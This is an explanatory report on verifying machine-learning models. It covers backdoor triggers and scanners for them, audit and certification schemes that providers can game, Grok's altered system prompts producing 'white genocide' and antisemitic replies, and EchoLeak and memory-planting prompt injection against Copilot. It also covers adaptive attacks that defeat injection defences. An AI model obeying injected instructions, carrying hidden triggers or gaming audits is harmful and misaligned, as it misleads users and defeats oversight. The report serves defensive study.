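Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a fixed position was at least 512. Under a hard one, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the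 defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The argument covers backdoors that depend only on the labels in poisoned data. It does not apply to the signature backdoor or to tampered random numbers. It also assumes the defender already has many examples of the trigger, but a bank that has just downloaded a model has none.

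### Scanning language models for triggers

Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that tries to find the trigger from the model alone. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. When a tester prompts such a model with the special markers that structure a conversation, it often reproduces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious fragments from this text and tests each one for signs of a trigger. These signs include the model concentrating on the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becoming much more predictable.

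Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that an approximate or partial trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check models offered only as online services. It needs no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

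According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

That uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who scans many models. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models on a public website have a backdoor, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The scanner would flag about 88 of the backdoored models and miss the other 12 or so. It would also flag 999 clean models, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

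Detection rates also depend on the type of backdoor. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other kinds. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test checked only whether the poison surfaces in random output, and the paper did not report results for the complete scanner on this model.

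In a larger test, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights each. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke the behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreak prompts, which can work whether or not the model has a backdoor.

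Testing candidate words one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, which is manageable. Testing every ordered pair of words from the list would take about 86 billion. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious, even if nobody can find a trigger.

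Triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic models, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

The task is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a fixed phrase. Patterns inside the models separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these patterns did not control the switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. Disabling certain other patterns suppressed it. These methods could help investigators after an incident, when they have an example of the trigger.

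### What a clean test result supports

If n random tests reveal no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar inputs is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, that limit is about three failures in a million. The limit is useful for estimating accidental errors, but it does not apply to inputs that someone has designed to make the model fail.

A positive finding is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a scan produces a phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave, the bank can confirm this itself without trusting anyone's account of where the model came from. The value of a negative finding depends on how a backdoor might have got in. If it could only have come from mislabelled data, a scan has a reasonable chance of finding it, and investigators could work out the rule behind its triggers after seeing enough of them. If the supplier could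 choose the weights or the random numbers, it may have planted a backdoor that no feasible test can expose.

The bank cannot tell these situations apart by examining the model. It needs a trustworthy record of who trained it, what data and code they used, and who supplied the random numbers. Without such a record, the bank can report a downloaded model's accuracy on ordinary applications and which known triggers have no effect, but it has no basis for claiming that nobody else can control the model's decisions. Even a complete record would not rule out poisoning, because an honest developer can unknowingly train on 250 bad documents. The bank would therefore still have reason to scan the model.

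## Models built to pass a certification they do not deserve

A company can deceive an auditor by building a model that performs well only in the audit. The company controls the training data, the training program and the weights, so defences that rely on its honesty do not help. The auditor also sees less than the company does, and sometimes only what the company chooses to show.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

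Auditors who cannot read a model's weights often ask which features drive its decisions. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, estimate this by making many copies of one applicant's record with altered features, collecting the model's decision on each copy, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. A feature with a large weight in that sum counts as important.

The altered copies often describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so a model can tell most of them apart from real applicants. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that used only race or gender to decide on realistic records and a harmless feature to decide on artificial ones. The table shows how often race or gender was no longer the most important feature in the explanation.

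| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers were meant to agree with the openly biased classifier on real records. Those designed to fool LIME did so on 100% of records, and those designed to fool SHAP did so on 75% to 91%. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against both kinds of classifier.

A fairness test on real records would have easily exposed these models, because a classifier that decides by race or gender alone has an SPD of 1. Measuring a model's decisions is therefore a stronger check than examining explanations of them, provided the auditor can trust the measurement.

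### Auditing a model without seeing it

An insurer might use a model to approve or deny claims and regard that model as a trade secret. Two cryptographic tools still let an auditor check the model's accuracy.

A commitment fixes the model without revealing it. The insurer combines the weights h with a long random number ρ, computes a hash of the two, and publishes the result:

c = Commit(h; ρ)

The insurer cannot later produce a different model that matches c, and nobody can feasibly work out h from c. The random number prevents a competitor from confirming a guess at the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) suggests publishing hashes of the training data as well as the weights.

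A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. For example, someone can prove to a colour-blind auditor that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The auditor hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A prover who sees the difference can always tell whether the auditor swapped them, but one who is bluffing has to guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. The auditor is convinced without learning which ball is which colour.

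In the insurer's audit, the commitment and the audit cases are public, while the weights and the random number stay private. The insurer proves that the model behind the commitment is accurate enough on the audit cases. Once the model is in service, the insurer can attach to each decision a proof that the same model produced it. With these proofs, the insurer cannot pass the audit with one model and use another.

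### What the proof leaves out

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that an insurer can obey all these rules and still cheat. With n audit cases S, each consisting of a claim x and the correct decision y, the proof establishes that

(number of cases in S with h(x) ≠ y) / n ≤ t

where t is the largest error rate the auditor accepts. The public cares about a different quantity, the error rate on new claims from the whole population D:

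P[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ t, for (x, y) drawn from D

The audit result is good evidence of how the model will treat new claims only if the insurer built the model without knowing the audit cases S. An insurer that sees S before committing to a model can prepare training data that make the model decide those cases correctly and treat other claims however the insurer likes. The insurer may well see S, because auditors often use public datasets, and companies that audit a supplier's model typically disclose their test data.

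Requiring proof of correct training does not prevent this attack, because the insurer does follow the training procedure and the deception is in the data. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A valid proof means that the insurer knows a dataset from which the stated procedure produces the committed model, but it does not restrict where that dataset came from.

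### How large the gap can be

Luck and colleagues tested the attack mainly on decision trees, using six public datasets. They set aside 30% of each dataset to represent new cases and used 1,000 records for the audit, or 500 for the small German credit dataset. The table includes their most striking results and two variations.

| Model and purpose | Measure | In the audit | On fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
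| Decision tree, made inaccurate | Accuracy | Over 99% | Under 30% |
| Decision tree, made unfair to one sex | SPD | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Decision tree, made to deny claims | Accuracy | Near 100% | About 60% |
| Neural network, employment data | Accuracy | 88.8% | 69.8% |

The 30% figure comes from an attacker who wanted the model to be wrong, and few companies would want that. The model in the third row reflects a more realistic motive. It denied nearly everyone outside the audit, but its denial rate in the audit stayed close to that of an honestly built model. Its accuracy on fresh cases was still about 60% only because denial was the correct answer in about 60% of them.

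The attack is less certain to work on other types of model, because the proof that it succeeds covers only decision trees trained until they fit every record. A modified version worked on XGBoost with all three datasets that Luck and colleagues tried. The neural network was 88.8% accurate in the audit and would have failed a 95% requirement.

An auditor could also ask for proof that the training data resemble the audit data. Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values spread, but neither detected the attack. For the ages of people in one class, the t-test statistic was 0.65 with honest training data and 0.003 with the attacker's. A larger value indicates a greater difference, so the attacker's data matched the audit data more closely than the honest data did. An auditor might treat such a close match as a warning,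 but the attacker could make the match less close, at some risk of failing the audit.

### Certificates of private training

A provider can also obtain a misleading privacy certificate without knowing any audit data. *Confidential-DPproof*, a scheme from 2024, lets a provider prove that it trained a model with DP-SGD, the noisy training algorithm described earlier, without revealing the model or the data. But the provider decides how many records describe each person. If the training set contains eight copies of a customer's record, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record weakens to ε = 8 for the customer, which guarantees her very little privacy.

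Luck and colleagues argue this from theory and do not measure how much more a model would reveal. The provider's motive is less obvious than in the accuracy attack, because the provider already has the records. It might duplicate some of them to make the model more accurate on certain customers. Duplicates can also arise innocently, for example when someone takes out several loans.

One possible fix is for each person to sign their record with their own cryptographic key. The provider would then prove that every training record has a different person's signature. Luck and colleagues leave it to future research to make such a scheme efficient and prove it secure. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a related proof that an authority has signed a language model's training data. This would stop a provider from using an unauthorised dataset, but the authority would have to check for duplicates before signing.

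### How common the weakness is

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six certify accuracy. Their designers do not specify when the provider sees the audit data but suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The other three are two fairness schemes and *Confidential-DPproof*. In these, the provider chooses or supplies the data that the certificate depends on.

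Three schemes resisted the attack. Kang and colleagues (2022) make the provider commit to its model before the customer reveals the test cases. Both sides also pay a deposit, and the provider loses its own if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. *FairProof* issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case, and *OATH* checks the queries that customers actually send. But all three schemes prove something only about the cases they check, and the papers do not work out what follows for the wider population.

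The cryptographic proofs in the vulnerable schemes are correct, but they establish less than a customer would assume. Some newer papers state this limit explicitly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) aims to certify that a model will work on new data, but it does not cover providers that forge the training dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers large language models, prevents a provider from claiming a score that its model does not reach on a public set of texts, but the provider could still have trained the model to do well on those texts.

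### Committing before the auditor draws the test

Luck and colleagues define a certification as secure if a model that meets the requirement on the whole population almost always passes and one that falls clearly short almost always fails, however the provider built it. The provider must also be unable to change the model after committing to it, and the auditor must learn nothing about the model except whether it passed. The guarantee of failure is limited to models that fall clearly short because a finite sample cannot separate a model that just meets the requirement from one that just misses it.

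Their protocol has three steps:

1. The insurer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws audit cases at random from the population and sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves that the committed model meets the requirement on those cases.

The vulnerable version has the same steps but reverses the first two. Under the secure order, the insurer learns the cases only after it can no longer change the model. Each case then has the same chance of exposing an error as any new claim, even if the insurer filled its training data with forgeries. The auditor does not have to inspect the training data or detect the forgeries.

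The three vulnerable accuracy schemes can supply the proof in the third step without further changes. *Confidential-PROFITT*, one of the fairness schemes, would need more work because it also checks fairness at points inside a decision tree. The protocol offers no ready solution for private training, because the provider must choose the data and no set of fresh cases directly measures ε.

### How many fresh cases an audit needs

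To estimate accuracy to within a margin d with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

cases, where p is the true accuracy and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the average that covers 95% of a bell curve. The worst case is p = 0.5. With a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or about 2,400 cases. A model with 85.5% accuracy needs only about 1,190. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples either number.

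A certificate usually has to be more reliable than that, because a provider may be trying to get a bad model through. Luck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on the bell curve:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, the right side is about 0.0007. With 40,000 cases, the auditor gets the same reliability for δ = 0.01.

The protocol passes a model if its measured error is at most t + δ, so that a provider whose true error is t rarely fails through bad luck. The auditor can then be confident that the true error is at most t + 2δ. If t is 5% and δ is 2 points, a model passes with a measured accuracy of 93%, and the certificate guarantees only 91%. An auditor who wants to guarantee 95% has to require a measured accuracy of 97%, and an honest provider then needs a true accuracy of about 99% to be almost sure of passing. Using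 more test cases would narrow these gaps between measured and true accuracy.

Checking fairness takes more data, because the guarantee depends on the size of the smaller group in the sample. The measured SPD may exceed the target by 2δ, and the true SPD by 4δ. With δ = 0.02, the auditor needs about 10,400 people from each group to keep the chance of a wrong result below 0.1%. The auditor can then certify that the true SPD is below 0.1 only if the measured SPD is at most 0.06. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, a simple random sample would need about 104,000 people. Drawing equal numbers from each group reduces this to about 20,800.

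Auditors need large samples mainly to judge models near the pass mark. A handful of new cases can expose gross cheating. A model that is right 60% of the time has less than a one in a trillion chance of getting at least 95 of 100 new cases right. An auditor with little money should therefore still spend some of it on new cases, even if most of the test comes from a public dataset.

Finding the correct answers often takes the most time. If an expert takes half an hour to decide whether the insurer should have paid a claim, 2,400 claims take 1,200 hours and 10,000 take 5,000. A lender may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay. The cryptographic proof also takes longer as the number of cases grows.

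The auditor also needs access to the right population. If only the insurer holds recent claims, it can offer a selection that makes the model look good, and a random sample from that selection will preserve the bias.

### Why old test cases lose their value

The insurer usually sees the audit cases during the proof, so they are no longer secret when it submits its next model. Suppose it already knows a fraction k of the cases and prepares a model that decides all of those correctly. If the model's accuracy on other cases is a, then

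expected audit accuracy = k + (1 − k) · a

For the claims model with a true accuracy of 60%, an audit that reuses 90% of its cases gives a score of 96%, enough to pass a requirement of 95%. Replacing half of the cases lowers the score to 80%, and the model fails. A model with a true accuracy of 92% could still pass the half-new audit, with a score of 96%. The auditor can avoid this problem by scoring the new cases separately.

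The experiments give some support to the claim that partial knowledge is enough. However, they do not isolate the effect of knowing more cases, because the attacker also mislabelled more of the other training records as it used more of the audit data.

Fresh cases do not help if the provider can keep resubmitting a bad model until it passes. A model with a 5% chance of passing each audit has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent audits. The auditor therefore has to record failures and limit repeat attempts.

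Luck and colleagues discuss two alternatives to collecting a new dataset for every audit. Secure multiparty computation could keep the audit cases hidden from the provider throughout, so the auditor could reuse them. The auditor could instead check customers' real cases continuously while the model is in service, as *OATH* does. This needs no separate test set, but some customers will already have received bad decisions by the time a fault shows up.

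### Hiding the auditor's questions

A provider that has not committed to a model can cheat more simply, by giving the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and removed what it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam advertisements than they would have with other search terms.

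Few false answers are needed to pass a fairness audit. If n_min is the number of people in the smaller group, the provider has to change at least

(true SPD − permitted SPD) · n_min

answers. For the bank with an SPD of 0.17, a limit of 0.1 and 1,000 people in each group, 70 false answers out of 2,000 would do.

Auditors can plant questions for which they already know the model's true answer, for example because they asked the same questions earlier as ordinary customers. With 20 such questions, and an 80% chance that the bank fails to recognise each one, they would catch the bank about 43% of the time.

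Godinot and colleagues have the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will check and lock in its answers. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones were read. To cheat, the provider has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, since it does not know which ones the auditor checks.

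In their experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For race in the COMPAS data, with 20 planted questions, the chance rose from 37% to 60%. But they assumed that the provider would hide half of its disparity in an ordinary audit and remove all of it under the new protocol. That assumption alone doubles the share of false answers. Their formula gives a number of changes sufficient for the provider to pass, but a provider willing to take a moderate risk could make fewer.

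If the 2,000 audit questions were hidden among 20,000, falsifying about 870 answers would give the bank an 80% chance of passing. The protocol forces the bank to falsify far more answers in total, but their share rises only from 3.5% to 4.3%, and the chance of detection only from 43% to about 51%. The protocol also works poorly when one group is small. In a dataset of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8%, the provider was caught less than 3% of the time, even with 50 planted questions.

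The insurer must still commit to a model first, even if the selection is hidden, because if it saw all 20,000 questions before training, it could prepare a model for every one of them. The questions also have to resemble real cases, or good answers to them will be little evidence of how the insurer treats its customers.

### Drift, rare triggers and permitted errors

Even a sound certificate applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Suppose the claims model is right about 97% of car claims and 70% of flood claims, and floods account for 2% of claims. Its overall accuracy is 96.5%. If floods rise to 30% of claims after a wet winter, accuracy falls to 88.9%, although the insurer has not changed the model and every proof is still valid. The auditor would need to monitor the mix of claims and repeat the audit when it shifts.

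Fresh random cases are also unlikely to include the rare triggers discussed in the previous section. The commitment requires the insurer to keep using the model that passed, so any backdoor in it stays in place.

An accuracy requirement also leaves the insurer free to choose which cases to get wrong. If the permitted error is 5%, the insurer could wrongly deny half of the most expensive tenth of claims and decide every other claim correctly. The audit would correctly measure 95% accuracy. To find the problem, the auditor would have to measure wrongful denials separately for expensive claims, using enough fresh claims of that kind to get a reliable result.

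## Grok and Microsoft 365 Copilot: behaviour changed through instructions

If the insurer used a language model, a commitment to its weights would not prevent changes in how the model treats customers, because its answers also depend on all the text it receives along with a question. Anyone who controls part of that text can change the model's behaviour without retraining it or altering its files. An insider did this to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and researchers showed that an outsider could do it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

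### How text steers a model with fixed weights

When someone asks an assistant a question, the software around the model joins several texts together and passes them to the model. The model then assigns each possible next word a probability

P(next word | θ, s, m, d, q)

where θ is the weights, s the system prompt, m the assistant's memory, d any documents and q the question. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The memory holds facts and preferences from earlier conversations. The documents are emails, files or web pages that the software retrieves because they seem relevant.

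The bank's credit model keeps instructions and data apart. It multiplies an applicant's income by a weight, and nothing the applicant enters as income can change that rule. A language model has no such boundary, because s, m, d and q all reach it as text. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over documents, but the program does not enforce this learned tendency. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this weakness by supplying text that the model treats as instructions.

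A hash of the weights covers only θ, so it would have matched throughout all the incidents below.

### The February 2025 change to Grok

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, users of the social network X found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported on screenshots from a user who posts as Wyatt Walls. The instruction seemed to limit Grok's use of sources critical of the two men, though Walls briefly got around it.

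Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Grok 3 was so new that the instruction cannot have been in its prompt for much more than a week.

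The users' screenshots match the wording xAI confirmed, but only Babuschkin's word supports the account of who made the change and why. He also said the system was working as it should because xAI keeps its prompts open. But xAI had let one employee deploy the instruction alone, and it was users who found it. The Decoder (2025) questioned how open the prompts were, since Grok was also instructed not to reveal them. Babuschkin said this was a precaution to keep Grok from accidentally including the prompts in its answers.

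### The May 2025 change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. For several hours that day, its replies included false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what people had asked. Cheddar describes one exchange that began with the streaming service Max. Many of the irrelevant replies were coherent, and some cited murder statistics.

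xAI explained the incident on Thursday night, more than a day and a half after the change. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change
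- add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them

The public replies show what Grok did, and their sudden start and end suggest that someone changed its instructions rather than retrained it. xAI did not publish the altered text, name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) also reported the bypassed review, but its only source for this was xAI's statement. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the change was unauthorised, and a company in this position has an interest in blaming one person. When users asked Grok, its answer attributed the behaviour to "some rogue employee", but a chatbot can produce a made-up explanation or repeat one from the news.

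Without the altered text, it is also hard to tell which other answers the change affected. Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the change was responsible.

### The July 2025 update

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July 2025 that xAI had changed Grok's instructions so that it would assume media viewpoints are biased. That day, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's replies on X that evening.

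xAI later blamed a different change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that an update to "an upstream code path" had altered Grok's behaviour from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The Californian television station KEYT reported that the update was active for 16 hours. The instructions that xAI considered responsible described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and called for replies that reflected the tone of the original post.

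xAI presented this as an update that went wrong, with no mention of an unauthorised edit. That does not prove that anyone reviewed the instructions. If someone did, the July episode was not a security compromise, and a rule requiring two people to approve each change would not have prevented it unless one of them had foreseen the effect.

Reviewers may find it difficult to predict how a new system prompt will change a model's behaviour. Patrick Hall, whose 2019 list of attacks is discussed above, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If so, reading a new prompt is a poor substitute for running the model with it on a wide range of questions.

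### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts, but in July the published versions were incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison looked for the wording that xAI had blamed and found that it did not appear anywhere in the published history. Someone who had read every published prompt would have had no warning. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand, and recommended having it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

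Later evidence about Grok's prompts is better. Willison (2025) describes changes to Grok 4's prompts that xAI published in mid-July, including one meant to stop the model from basing its identity on what other people had written about it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI regularly released the full prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X. Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their most advanced systems. Even for Grok, outsiders cannot verify that the running system receives the published prompt and nothing else.

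The other two promises are even harder to check from outside. If the monitoring team was in place by July, it did not stop a harmful update from staying active for 16 hours. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again over racist posts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary and describes the posts as responses to users' prompts, so it is not evidence of another change to the system prompt.

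### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers questions about a company's own emails and files. If an employee of the bank asks about a customer's loan, Copilot searches everything the employee is allowed to read. It may retrieve both the confidential credit file and an email from a stranger that mentions the customer. It then puts both into the model's context, the text on which the model bases its answer. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them, and it can use the credit file to do so.

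EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind. Researchers at Aim Security found that one specially written email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider without the victim clicking on anything, which is called a "zero-click" flaw. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email got past it.

Copilot had permission to read the credit file because the employee did. The failure was that a stranger's email could influence how Copilot used that permission. The bank's privacy tests would not have revealed this, because they cover a model's training data, whereas Copilot retrieved the file when it answered the question.

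The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, received a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the fix in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix itself, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists no version number for the product. A bank that retests software only when its version number changes would have had no reason to retest Copilot.

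The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Microsoft went further and said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, but customers had to rely on Microsoft for that assurance.

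### Instructions planted in assistants' memory

An instruction in an email affects the conversations in which the assistant retrieves that email, but one that gets into the assistant's memory can affect every later conversation with that user. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were trying to exploit this with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", mostly on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it.

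Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. It found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools create such buttons, and their makers promote them as a way to get assistants to cite a website more often.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. However, a search of email traffic misses companies that put the buttons only on their websites.

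This kind of manipulation is hard to notice. A supplier gains commercially if an assistant recommends it slightly more often, and has no reason to want obviously bad answers. The user may get a biased recommendation weeks after the click and see no connection. A tester who asks the assistant the same question from a new account will get a normal answer, because the instruction is stored only in the assistant's memory for the affected user.

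### Controls against insiders

Grok's prompt changes and EchoLeak call for different controls, and planted memories fit neither group well.

| Control | Unauthorised prompt change | Instructions in an outsider's email or document | Instructions planted in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Prevents it, unless someone can bypass the review | No effect | No effect |
| Version history | Shows who changed what and allows quick reversal | No effect | Helps if the assistant records where each memory came from |
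| Regular test questions | Detect broad changes | Miss attacks on individual users | Miss them if the tester uses a new account |
| Limits on tools | Little effect on what the model writes | Limit what an attacker can steal or change | Little effect on biased advice |

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether staff can bypass a review. Suppose 50 employees can edit a chatbot's prompt, and each has a 1% chance of making a harmful edit each year. Without any review, the chance of at least one harmful edit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a second person has to approve every edit and misses 5% of the harmful ones, the chance falls to about 2.5%. If one edit in ten bypasses the review, the chance rises to about 7%. It would still be about 4.9% if reviewers caught every harmful edit they saw, whereas closing the bypass would return it to about 2.5%.

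The software that loads the prompt could close the bypass by rejecting any text without two recorded approvals. The check has to cover everything that reaches the model as an instruction. In July 2025, the instructions that xAI blamed came from code elsewhere in the system, so a check on the main prompt file alone could have missed them.

A version history records each change, its author and the time, and makes it easy to restore the previous text. xAI could say roughly when someone changed the prompt in May, which suggests that it had such a record. Regular test questions could have detected that change within minutes, because Grok was giving irrelevant answers to questions on many subjects. They would have detected the February change only if they had included a question about who spreads misinformation.

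### Controls against outsiders

Approvals and version histories for the prompt do not help against an outsider who sends an email, because the outsider does not edit the prompt. The operator has to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in the documents it reads, and limit what can happen when it does.

Suppose the bank uses an assistant to summarise the business plans that loan applicants submit, and one applicant's plan contains a hidden instruction to describe the business as low-risk. The bank can separate data from authority by having the credit model make the decision from income and debt figures obtained elsewhere. The hidden instruction might still produce a flattering summary, but it cannot get the loan approved. If the assistant also cannot send messages outside the bank, the applicant cannot use it to steal other customers' files.

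*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes three features that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An office assistant needs access to private files and incoming email to be useful, so restricting how data can leave is usually the most practical option.

Planted memories are harder to deal with because the request appears in the box where users type their questions, so software that separates a user's instructions from outside text may classify the request as the user's. An assistant could ask for confirmation before storing anything that came from a link. Microsoft lets Copilot users view and delete stored memories, and advises security teams to search for links that point to assistants and contain phrases such as "trusted source".

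### How well defences hold against adaptive attackers

Many developers test their defences with a fixed list of known injections, but a real attacker can revise the text after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the others were against prompt injection. An attack program proposed texts, scored the results and used the best texts to write new ones. The table shows results for several of the prompt injection defences.

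| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
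| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Few real attackers would get that much feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) supports this view. It describes a public contest to attack an email assistant, in which detectors blocked many attacks that would otherwise have worked.

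Newer models resist known injections better but remain vulnerable to adaptive ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing AI agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injected text, the success rate rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five.

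Some of this increase could come from repetition alone. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of 64 would succeed about 27% of the time. The actual rate was 65%, which suggests that revising the text made a large difference. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, far above the actual 31%, so many tasks probably remained resistant however often the attacker tried.

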